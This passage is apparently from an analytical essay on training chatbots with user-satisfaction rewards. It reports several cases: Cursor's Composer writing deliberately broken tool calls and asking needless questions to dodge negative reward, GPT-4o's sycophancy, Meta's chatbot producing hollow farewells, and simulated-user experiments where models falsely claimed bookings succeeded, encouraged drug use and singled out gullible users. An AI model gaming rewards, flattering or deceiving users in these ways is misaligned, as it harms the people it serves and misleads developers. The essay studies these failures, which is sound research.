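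Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make no such assumption. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward when a starting policy is followed. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than it was under the starting policy. In one of their examples, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys as long as people drive normally, but a program that controls some of the cars can raise the average speed while making journeys longer. By this definition, the three-reply model is reward hacking at β = 0.05 but not at β = 0.2, even though flattery has already become more than six times as common at β = 0.2.

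They prove that a penalty on a different measure of distance guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward, and that a proxy with a stronger correlation needs less of it. For single replies, the measure is the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y) − 1

χ² rises much faster than KL when a rare reply becomes common. Between β = 0.2 and β = 0.05 in the table, KL grows about fourfold, while χ² grows from 1.7 to 30. If the developer penalises χ² instead of KL, the best penalty strength gives 91% kind replies and 9% flattering ones, with a true value of 0.83. No KL penalty gives a true value above 0.74. A χ² penalty that is too weak still fails, and the advantage over KL depends on flattery being rare to begin with. If the starting model already flattered a third of its users, making flattery more common would raise neither χ² nor KL by much.

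Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar regulation and RLHF. Training with the χ² penalty often achieved a higher true reward than training with a KL penalty, and the results depended less on the penalty's strength. They recommend applying the χ² penalty to the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions. In a long chatbot conversation, those situations include users' replies, which a developer cannot obtain without real or simulated users.

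### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley faces

Researchers argued about using recognised emotion as a reward long before anyone could test it on a capable language model. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed it as a way to make advanced AI safe. He thought written laws for robots would always be ambiguous and that it was better to give machines the right motives. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this learned recognition permanently into more complex machines as the source of their rewards. Those machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness and treat the predictions as rewards, much as a reward model predicts users' sentiment. Hibbard warned against maximising a single number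 such as average happiness, since a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected that such a machine would appear to work only while it was weak. In a 2003 mailing-list exchange, he suggested that it could satisfy its reward with a happiness drug or vast numbers of tiny mannequins. He gave a more famous version of the objection in a draft book chapter he circulated in 2006. If engineers trained a neural network to tell smiling faces from frowning ones and used its output to reward a superintelligent AI, the AI might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

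Hibbard's best-known answer is that this scenario contradicts itself. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) wrote that it requires an AI clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person. In an email of 7 June 2006, he asked Yudkowsky to say which part would fail. He argued that if reinforcement learning could not produce intelligence, there was no danger, and if it could, the AI should be able to use that intelligence to recognise people.

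Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as the designer would wish. In an email of 12 June 2006, he wrote that any superintelligence could see that a smiley face is not a person, but its reward depends on which of the two counts as "happy", and the training pictures do not settle that. His essay *Magical Categories* explains that there are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and 2 to the power of that number of ways to divide them into smiles and everything else. Any realistic set of labelled pictures fits an enormous number of these divisions, some of which count smiley faces as smiles. He gives the example, which he says may not be true, of a network meant to detect tanks that learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones, because all the photographs of tanks had been taken in cloudy weather.

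The AI would not correct the mistake even if it understood what its designers had meant. In an email of 6 June 2006, Yudkowsky argued that an AI does not receive its code as instructions that it can reject if they seem foolish, because the code determines its choices. While the AI was weak, it could not make microscopic smiling faces, so nobody would have labelled one as a mistake. Once it could make them, people's frowns would count for very little against trillions of artificial smiles.

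Hibbard made a stronger reply than the charge of contradiction when he pointed out, in an email of 5 June 2006, that he had dropped the idea of permanent recognition in 2004. In the revised design, the AI keeps learning what human happiness is and is rewarded when people agree with its classifications. In an email of 15 June 2006, he added that people also learn from limited examples, yet agree on nearly all classifications well enough to understand one another. A sufficiently intelligent system rewarded for agreeing with them would learn the same categories and, like people, would not classify a microscopic smiley face as a person.

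Hibbard also asked critics to attack a better version of his proposal, in which the AI counts the dead as maximally unhappy, so it has no reason to kill unhappy people. It also gives unhappiness more weight than happiness, gains nothing from changing the number of people, and models what makes each person happy in the long run. When another member of the list objected that the AI could simply switch on everybody's pleasure centres, he answered that the target was long-term life satisfaction, which people recognise in someone who has love, friends and meaningful work, but which hardly anyone would recognise in a person with a permanently stimulated brain. He had made a similar point in a 2003 email, writing that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

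Yudkowsky's objection succeeds against Hibbard's 2001 proposal. That design already contained the contradiction Hibbard saw in Yudkowsky's scenario, because simple machines learn to recognise happiness and more complex ones then pursue what the simple ones recognise. The objection is weaker against the revised design, where the recogniser can improve along with the rest of the system. Yudkowsky replies in *Magical Categories* that the AI would then mass-produce whatever its classifier accepted as people saying "Yes, that's happiness!" This assumes that the classifier of agreement also makes errors that the AI could exploit, which is plausible but harder to show than for a network that stopped learning years earlier.

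In 2012, Hibbard argued that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn human values. Luke Muehlhauser, who then led the Singularity Institute, replied in *Muehlhauser Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* that the ability to learn human values does not give a machine a motive to act on them. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, took Hibbard's side. He argued that an intelligent system would know that its reasoning can go wrong, and would treat its programmers' protests as evidence that it had. He also expected safe systems to balance many weak constraints instead of maximising one explicit quantity. A chatbot trained to maximise a single sentiment score lacks that protection.

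Later experiments support part of each position. Hibbard was right that recognition would improve. Language models found frustrated callers far more reliably than older classifiers did, and larger reward models in the study by Gao and colleagues suffered less from overoptimisation. GPT-4's ability to follow instructions and respect moral limits has led some people to ask whether alignment is easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues expected. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* discusses this question and stresses that Yudkowsky and his colleagues never claimed AI would fail to understand human values.

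The evidence favours Yudkowsky on the link between intelligence and motive. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model, but the larger had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores as the smaller, so a more capable policy did not make up for a faulty reward. The model that wrote about weddings had written ordinary stories before, so it could presumably have told a fitting ending from an absurd one, but its reward depended on the classifier. Neither result tests Hibbard's revised design, in which the recogniser keeps learning from people. The results also provide little evidence about an AI that nobody can stop, because researchers who see a model writing only about weddings can end the training.

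Hibbard eventually gave up the proposal for a different reason. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he still rejected the smiley-face argument but accepted that an AI with his reward would change people to make them easier to satisfy. Even a perfect classifier of human happiness would not prevent that.

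## Satisfaction signals in commercial products

Meta, OpenAI and Cursor have each described what happened when they trained a product on signs of satisfaction from live users. Their accounts cover far more people than the academic experiments, but the companies chose what to publish, and only Meta gives enough figures for outsiders to check its conclusions.

Users of Meta AI and ChatGPT click a heart or a thumb, while Cursor and some other companies infer satisfaction from what users write or do. Counting clicks doesn't require interpreting sarcasm or dialect, so even a perfect sentiment classifier would not prevent the failures that come from training on clicks.

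| Product | Signal | Clicked or inferred | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | hearts on replies | clicked | training and testing |
| ChatGPT | thumbs up and down | clicked | training and testing |
| Cursor's Composer | what happens to its edits, and dissatisfied messages | inferred from behaviour and text | testing, and at least partly training |
| Hume AI's voice interface | users' reactions | inferred, probably from voice | training, according to the company |
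| Claude Code | swearing and complaints | inferred from text | monitoring |

### Meta's reward for hearts

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. Han and colleagues preferred this signal to thumbs ratings partly because new users who gave hearts were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. Hearts were more strongly linked to continued use than a thumbs-up was, even after adjusting for how much each person used the chatbot on the first day. The researchers say developers could also use the sentiment of the user's next message in this way.

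Their reward model, built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, was trained on a million conversations, 100,000 of which had a heart on the reply being scored. It scored a reply with a heart above one without 85% of the time. But the two replies came from different conversations, and hearts are much more common in some topics than in others, so the reward model could get many comparisons right from the topic alone. When it is used to train a language model, it has to compare replies to the same message.

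Han and colleagues tested whether a reward model can learn from replies labelled separately rather than in pairs. On a public dataset, its accuracy was only about 3% lower than that of a model trained on pairs. However, they had randomly kept either the better or the worse reply from each pair, so the topic gave no clue to the label. Topic does help predict which replies get hearts, which makes the real task harder.

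A comparison of ten versions of the chatbot is better evidence. The reward model's average score for each version on the same 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Meta had not trained any of the ten versions directly to earn hearts, so this result could not show what would happen once it did so.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In all three, the helpfulness reward had a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward had a weight of 0.3. The reward for predicted hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. They randomly assigned users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

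| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts per million prompts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The plausible range for the first figure is 0.7% to 18.7%, and even that may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one user can give many hearts. The 28% rise is too large to be due to chance.

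The reward model's average score rose by 18% and 33%, close to the real increases given their margins of error. The reward model therefore still predicted hearts fairly well after Meta had trained the chatbot to raise its score, but more hearts no longer meant better replies.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret, because the helpfulness score comes from another reward model and its zero point is arbitrary. On the usual scale for reward models trained on comparisons, a drop of 0.25 would mean expert annotators prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. That is a modest average loss per reply, but a chatbot with millions of users would repeat it very often.

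The most visible change was in tone. The replies became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and were rated as more positive by a sentiment classifier. Their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where warmth is much of what users come for.

### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the aggressive version replied "Bye!" each time and added that it would be there if the user needed anything. In another case, the user had only greeted the chatbot, and the high-scoring reply included "It was nice chatting with you." Both versions trained on hearts also ended replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

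The cause was in the training data. Satisfied users often gave a heart to the chatbot's last message as they finished a conversation. That message was often a farewell, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart. The heart may have been for the whole conversation, but the reward model attributed it to the farewell. Training then produced farewells without the good conversations that used to come before them.

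Most of the 28% rise in hearts must have come from something other than farewells, most likely the warmer tone. If a reply with "bye" is twice as likely to get a heart, raising the share of such replies from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to total hearts, though farewells worded differently may have added more. The warmer tone is harder to classify as a hack, because many users presumably enjoyed it.

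Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, because the moderate one did not repeat its goodbyes. But the moderate version already showed about 60% of the aggressive version's increase in "bye", and only a third of its increase in hearts, so a developer who looks for hacking only after conversations become absurd will find it late.

The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, although users gave some hearts to answers they thought were correct. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. Like the reward model that Peng and colleagues trained on reactions in WildChat, it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals. Filtering the training data barely reduced this problem, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it.

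### The withdrawn version of GPT-4o

Another case involving clicks began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. All users had it by the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday 27 April to reduce this behaviour, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

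OpenAI trains its chat models on several rewards, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to the chatbot's memory. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

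A new reward can weaken the influence of the old ones even when the developer leaves them unchanged. At Meta, helpfulness made up 70% of the total weight in the baseline but only 54% in the aggressive version, although its own weight was 0.7 in both. OpenAI has not published its weights or compared the update with and without the thumbs ratings. The explanation in its post-mortem is therefore plausible, but we can't estimate from it how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

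Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a firmer version of this account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that teams inside the company found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. They also report that OpenAI went back to a version from March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, its chief executive, described as too sycophantic. This complicates the explanation, because the reward added in April can't be responsible for flattery that was already present in the March version.

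However, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have influenced OpenAI's models before April, and the new reward may have strengthened that influence. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the withdrawal, describes such ratings as part of how it teaches its models in general.

### What OpenAI's tests missed

The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI instructed models in its guidelines to avoid sycophancy, but did not require them to pass a test for it before release. It gave more weight to the evaluation and user results than to the testers' impressions, and released the update.

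The trial with users was very unlikely to expose the problem, because OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If training has taught a model to please people who press thumbs-up, the number of thumbs-up will rise whether or not the replies are better. Meta's trial had the same weakness, since it used hearts as both the training reward and the measure of success, but Meta also had a separate helpfulness score, which showed a drop in helpfulness.

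OpenAI selected for user approval in training and again when it chose among the resulting models. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them down to a handful with high scores for intelligence and safety. The company then tested these on users, who preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and came back to it most often each day. Choosing a model this way is a weak form of best-of-n sampling, applied to whole models instead of replies.

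Users in the trial liked the update, but others complained about it within two days. OpenAI blames its focus on short-term feedback, which did not account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users may enjoy a compliment when comparing single replies but tire of compliments over a longer conversation. It is also possible that most users still liked the update and a vocal minority objected in public. OpenAI has not published the ratings that would distinguish these explanations. Under either one, the complaints that led OpenAI to withdraw the update included public criticism that no reward had captured.

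The withdrawn version was available for less than a week, so it can explain only a small part of the harm people have associated with ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. After the withdrawal, the sycophantic March version became the default again.

### What OpenAI has said and done since

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releasing models and to treat problems with personality, deception and reliability as reasons to stop a release, even when user trials go well. It also planned to give expert testers' impressions more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early. These changes add checks on the finished model. OpenAI also said it would revise how it uses feedback in the reward, to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

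Long-term satisfaction is a better aim but harder to measure. Han and colleagues warn that outcomes such as whether a user keeps returning are much harder to predict from a single reply than hearts are. A return visit is also not necessarily a sign of a good reply. The version that OpenAI withdrew had brought users back more often than its rivals, so a reward for daily use could have favoured it too.

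In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5, a less validating model, the default. Some users complained that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting*, the company says it wants a chatbot that helps people without drawing them into endless conversation. In October 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI could meet both aims if more people used the chatbot for shorter visits, but a developer that tracks daily users has a reason to favour whatever brings them back.

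OpenAI still considered user signals valuable after GPT-4o's sycophancy in April, its best-known failure with them. In a memo late that year, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". An article on the blog Low (2025) interprets this as a call to rely more on one-click feedback and less on professional evaluators, and links the same kind of feedback to GPT-4o's sycophancy. The instruction need not lead to the same problem again, because OpenAI could give the ratings less weight or test for flattery more carefully.

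Later reports concern the chatbot's style more than its rewards. TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* reports that OpenAI reduced "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Teasers invite another message, so a reward for continued use could encourage them, but their presence alone does not show which reward produced them. By October 2026, according to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian report, OpenAI was putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong. Its effort to remove sycophancy had by then lasted well over a year.

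### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, a model that edits files and runs commands for the user. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains its own model, Composer, on live use. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens from its interactions with users, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the model. If the new version passes a set of automated tests, Cursor releases it and repeats the cycle, which takes about five hours.

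Cursor prefers real users to simulated ones because a program can imitate a computer much more accurately than it can imitate the person using it. The experiments with simulated customers and emotional-support users give good reason to believe this. Because the cycle is short, each batch of feedback also concerns the current model or one very close to it. Feedback on a much older version would make the model more likely to continue in a direction that had already stopped helping. Even with fresh data, the rewards are so noisy that Cursor needs very large batches.

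In a trial with users, the new version of Composer 1.5 did better on three measures.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The second measure is the closest of these to a sentiment score because it depends on what users write. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how Cursor identifies such messages, but *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz's account of the company's testing, does. A language model reads the user's response to the agent's first output and judges whether the user was satisfied. A user who moves on to the next feature counts as satisfied, and one who pastes in an error report does not.

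This differs from scoring tone. Nam and colleagues had to keep pasted error reports out of their sentiment scores, whereas Cursor treats them as evidence that the agent's code failed. That is usually correct, though a user might also paste an old error that they now want the agent to fix. A user moving on to another task is weaker evidence of success, because they may not have run the code yet.

Heule and Katz describe this signal as a way to compare versions of the software around the model. In one trial, for example, a more expensive model for summarising conversations made almost no difference, so Cursor dropped the idea. Jackson and colleagues report dissatisfied messages among their trial's results and say that the rewards come from users' responses, but they do not list the rewards. It is therefore unclear whether Composer was trained directly to reduce dissatisfied messages or whether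 they fell because of training on something else.

The improvement is also hard to assess because Cursor gives no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. Part of the drop in dissatisfied messages could come from shorter waits, since people may complain less about the same code when it arrives sooner.

Cursor's earlier Tab model is a more reassuring example of training on live use. Tab suggests code as the user types, and the user accepts or ignores each suggestion, so the signal is closer to a click than to an inference from text. Cursor reports that after live training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the suggestions Tab stopped making seem to have been mostly unwanted. If the number of suggestions had fallen by half, the same rise in the acceptance rate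 would have meant that users were losing useful suggestions as well.

### Two ways Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which have to be in the correct format. Cursor at first excluded examples with invalid tool calls from the training data. Composer then learned to write a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward for failing.

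Cursor discarded examples with broken calls, so training on them could not directly make such calls more probable. The hack probably developed indirectly. On a very hard task, most honest attempts fail, and training makes them less probable. Since the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, something else must become more probable, and this was probably the broken calls, because training never penalised them. Cursor solved the problem by including broken calls as negative examples.

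In the other hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it was not penalised for code it didn't write. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, while a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept has an expected reward of −0.2, so the model does better to ask, even when the request is clear. If a needless question earned −0.3 instead, the model would do better to make any edit with more than a 35% chance of being kept.

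These invented numbers illustrate what Jackson and colleagues describe as an incentive that "never reverses". Asking for clarification is often right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't penalise it, so Composer always had an incentive to ask more. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had left the reward unchanged. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

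This hack could have improved both of Cursor's satisfaction measures. If a model makes only the safest edits, a larger share of them will stay in the code, and a user who is answering a question is less likely to complain about bad code. The problem showed up in the number of edits, which doesn't measure user satisfaction.

### Do real users catch reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to reward can have a loophole. But they argue that hacks are harder to get away with, because real users have work to finish and will object, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. Each hack acts as a bug report that helps Cursor improve the training. They add that "if our reward truly captures what users want", raising it must make the model better.

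The last step is true but assumes that the reward captures what users want, and the broken tool calls and needless questions arose because it did not. The two examples also don't show users catching the hacks. Cursor found the second by monitoring its own statistics, and Jackson and colleagues do not explain how it found the first. Both hacks may well have annoyed users, but in the first case Cursor was discarding the examples that would have recorded the annoyance.

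The argument works best for failures that users notice. A programmer who asks for a change and gets a broken command or an unnecessary question knows at once that the work is not done. If the code crashes when they run it, they will paste in the error. This feedback is much closer to a test of success than a heart reaction is, and Cursor gets it within an hour of most edits. To provide equally informative feedback, a simulated user would have to imitate both the programmer and the way the program fails.

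The reward works much less well for faults that stay hidden. Code with a security hole can run perfectly, and a user who is pleased with it will move on to the next feature. Cursor also measures the fraction of the agent's code that remains after fixed intervals, which can reveal problems that users find later. But code with a fault that nobody finds also remains, and the reward counts that code as a success, just as the readers in *GAUGE* approved of an agent that had left one T-shirt order unchanged.

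Users can also notice a behaviour and like it. People in OpenAI's trial preferred the flattering replies, and Meta's users gave more hearts to a less helpful chatbot. Users eventually exposed the flattery in GPT-4o by complaining in public, but the measures OpenAI had used to approve the release favoured it. Programmers are perhaps harder to please with warmth alone, because they can run the code, but a coding agent that confidently reports that a job is finished may still get fewer complaints than one that admits it hasn't tested a step.

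The five-hour cycle lets Cursor correct a bad reward and release the result the same day. But it leaves people little time to examine each version, so the decision to release depends mainly on automated tests. At OpenAI, the only warning came from experts who had spent time talking to the model.

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours without supervision before the user judges the complete result. They hope this feedback will be less frequent but clearer. It may show more clearly whether the result works, but a user who sees only the result has fewer chances to notice how the agent produced it.

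*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes the training of Composer 2.5, a newer model than Composer 1.5. Cursor started from Kimi 2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning in a simulated version of its agent software. Simulation therefore remains an important part of Cursor's training, even if real users have advantages.

### Other companies

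Hume AI makes a voice interface that responds to a speaker's tone as well as their words. At its launch in 2024, the company criticised other AI systems for relying on "superficial human ratings", according to Biometric Update's *Robots that know if we're sad or happy are coming*. Hume AI's *Emotional intelligence for any application* advertised an interface that learns from users' reactions by "optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". This is the clearest commercial claim to train on inferred feelings, and it is close to what Hibbard proposed in 2001. The advertisement doesn't show which reactions the company measured or whether users became happier.

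Hume AI's later article, *Emotional intelligence is a training-time property, not a prompt*, describes the reward as the main obstacle. It argues that checking whether a voice agent completed a booking is relatively easy, but a reward for emotional quality has to reflect how people perceive each spoken reply. That means judging whether the delivery suited the moment and whether the agent responded to what the user's voice conveyed. Such a reward scores the reply, whereas the earlier advertisement was about the user's happiness. An agent that delivers bad news in a fitting tone can deserve a high score even though the user is upset.

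Anthropic infers user satisfaction from messages, but no one has shown that it trains models on this signal. After Claude Code's source code leaked in March 2026, the developer Rahat Chowdhury noted that its keyword rule only records that a message was negative and does not change how the assistant behaves. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, replied that the company uses the signal to judge whether people are having a good experience and displays it on an internal chart, according to Futurism's *Rage Counter*. Alex Kim, who analysed the leak, told Scientific American that the chart would show whether frustration rises or falls from one release to the next.

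A keyword rule may be adequate for detecting a bad release even if it misses most frustrated users. If it always misses about the same share, a sudden rise in matches still suggests that a release has made things worse. Swearing at chatbots is also common enough to count. *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026) reports a survey in which about a third of American chatbot users said they had sworn at or insulted one.

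The chart could still mislead if the mix of users changes. NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* reports that men use 33% more derogatory language with chatbots than women do. If the share of men among users rose from 50% to 70% and each person sent the same number of messages, derogatory language would increase by almost 6% without any change in the product. Anthropic could avoid this by randomly assigning users to the releases it compares.

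Because the signal is not used as a reward, Claude has no incentive to, for example, hide a failed test to keep the user from swearing. That protection depends on how the company uses the data. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights organisation, warned in Scientific American that a signal collected for one purpose can move into other parts of a product without users expecting or agreeing to it. An engineer could turn the record of negative messages into a training reward without changing anything users see.

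## Raising the score by influencing the user

A satisfaction score depends on the user's state of mind, which the chatbot's replies affect. Training therefore favours replies that make users more likely to write happy messages, even if the replies don't help them. Hibbard gave up his proposal because of this problem, and the happiness drug in Yudkowsky's objection is an extreme case of it.

### From the reply to the score

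The chain of causes looks like this:

reply → user's state → user's message → score → training → later replies

The user's state includes their mood, beliefs, desires and willingness to continue. A reply can raise the score by changing this state and therefore what the user writes, whereas the classifier's mistakes affect only how the user's message is scored.

| How the score rises | Example | What has changed |
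|---|---|---|
| Pleasing the user | The chatbot finds the fault in a spreadsheet | The user has what they needed |
| Shifting mood or beliefs | The chatbot wrongly reports that it has fixed the fault | The user is satisfied because of a false belief |
| Discouraging complaint | The chatbot remarks that most people find its explanation easy | The user is still dissatisfied but keeps quiet |
| Keeping only users who are easily pleased | The chatbot's manner drives demanding users away | Nobody is more satisfied, but the average is higher |

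A classifier that could measure users' satisfaction directly would detect complaints they didn't voice. It would still give the highest score to a false report that satisfied the user, and it would miss users who had left.

Suppose 60 of a chatbot's 100 users are easy to please and score 0.8 on average, while the other 40 are demanding and score 0.3. The average across all users is 0.6. If 30 of the demanding users leave, the average rises to 0.73. Training on separate conversations does not directly reward a model for driving users away, but a developer who compares versions by their average score may choose a version that drives them away. The next round of training data will then come mostly from the users who stayed.

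### Simulated users who reward harmful replies

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns when users reward replies that harm or deceive them. They built four settings:

- Users of a therapy chatbot describe a harmful habit, such as gambling, drinking or theft, and want to hear that they can carry on.
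- Users ask for help with booking a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always returns an error that they cannot see.
- Users ask for advice on whether to do something risky for the first time, such as skipping their medication.
- Users ask political questions that reveal their own views.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 different openings for these conversations. A language model took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In the advice setting, a model also estimated the probability that the user would go ahead with the risky action, and the program drew the outcome at random with that probability. Users who went ahead reported a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. This setting therefore shows each step by which the chatbot's advice changes what the user does and, in turn, the score.

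The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the current version, labelled the top-rated sixteenth as good and the bottom-rated sixteenth as bad, and updated the model with KTO, the method Liu and colleagues had used on logged feedback. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

| Setting | Average rating before | Average rating after | What the model learned |
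|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 4.3 | 8.6 | to encourage the harmful habit |
| Booking | 2.9 | 8.3 | to claim that the booking had succeeded |
| Advice | 8.4 | 9.5 | to leave out the dangers |
| Politics | 6.8 | 9.6 | to agree with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one therapy conversation, a chef who had survived a heroin overdose asked about taking "just a small hit" before a food critic's visit, and the chatbot called it a great idea. In the advice setting, it told a transplant patient that missing one dose would probably make little difference. The patient skipped the dose and said it felt liberating, and the chatbot congratulated the patient.

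Some of this behaviour also appeared in settings the model had not been trained on. A model trained only on the advice conversations began to lie about bookings too, and its average rating in that setting rose from 2.9 to 7.7. Models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming. They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes to what a person values, which their experiments do not show. Their models mostly misinformed users or approved of something the users already wanted to do.

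### Singling out two users in a hundred

Because it is unrealistic to assume that everyone in therapy rewards bad advice, the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users. A small share were gameable, meaning they rated harmful replies highly, while the rest preferred good advice. Before each conversation, the chatbot received a short profile of the user, like the notes some chatbots keep about their users. The profiles of gameable users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other profiles suggested independence.

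Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to harm them and to treat everyone else properly. For example, one user was a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff. When he was described as independent, the model encouraged him to explore the causes of his anger. When the researchers changed only his character traits to those of a gameable user, it told him to shout more often.

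The average ratings show why training leads to this result. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users | Average if 2% are gameable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| Trained on gameable users only | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 | 7.13 |

A model that gave everyone harmful advice would get very low ratings from the 98% of users who aren't gameable, so training on the mixed group discourages that. But once the model can tell the two groups apart, it can raise its ratings from each separately, however small one of them is. Gameable users account for only 0.04 of the 0.39-point rise in the average rating, so a developer watching the average would have little reason to suspect a problem.

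Memory and personalisation affect which users are harmed. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, the chatbot had no way to identify the users who wanted validation, and it became more approving of everyone. When user profiles show who wants validation, the harm is concentrated on a few people and is harder to detect.

The model can also identify gameable users whose profiles don't mention gullibility. In further tests, half of the users were gameable, and the only clue was that their profiles said they liked red things, while the others' profiles said they liked blue. The model learned to use this clue even faster. When both groups opened with identical messages and the model could tell them apart only by their answers to its first reply, about 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% for the others.

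In an online post about the experiments, also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers suggest that the number of gameable users in the training data may matter more than the percentage. If so, a chatbot with 100 million users, two million of them gameable, is at greater risk than one with fewer users and the same 2% gameable.

### Filters, safety data and standard tests

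Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training on the rest. They tried several sets of instructions, including a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In other versions, they used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked well in every setting.

With a filter, the booking model learned to talk users out of bookings instead of lying about them. One user was considering a film festival pass but wondered whether reading subtitles would be tiring. The booking tool failed, but the chatbot did not mention the error. It agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film before buying a pass. A user who decides not to book never discovers the failure and so has no reason to complain.

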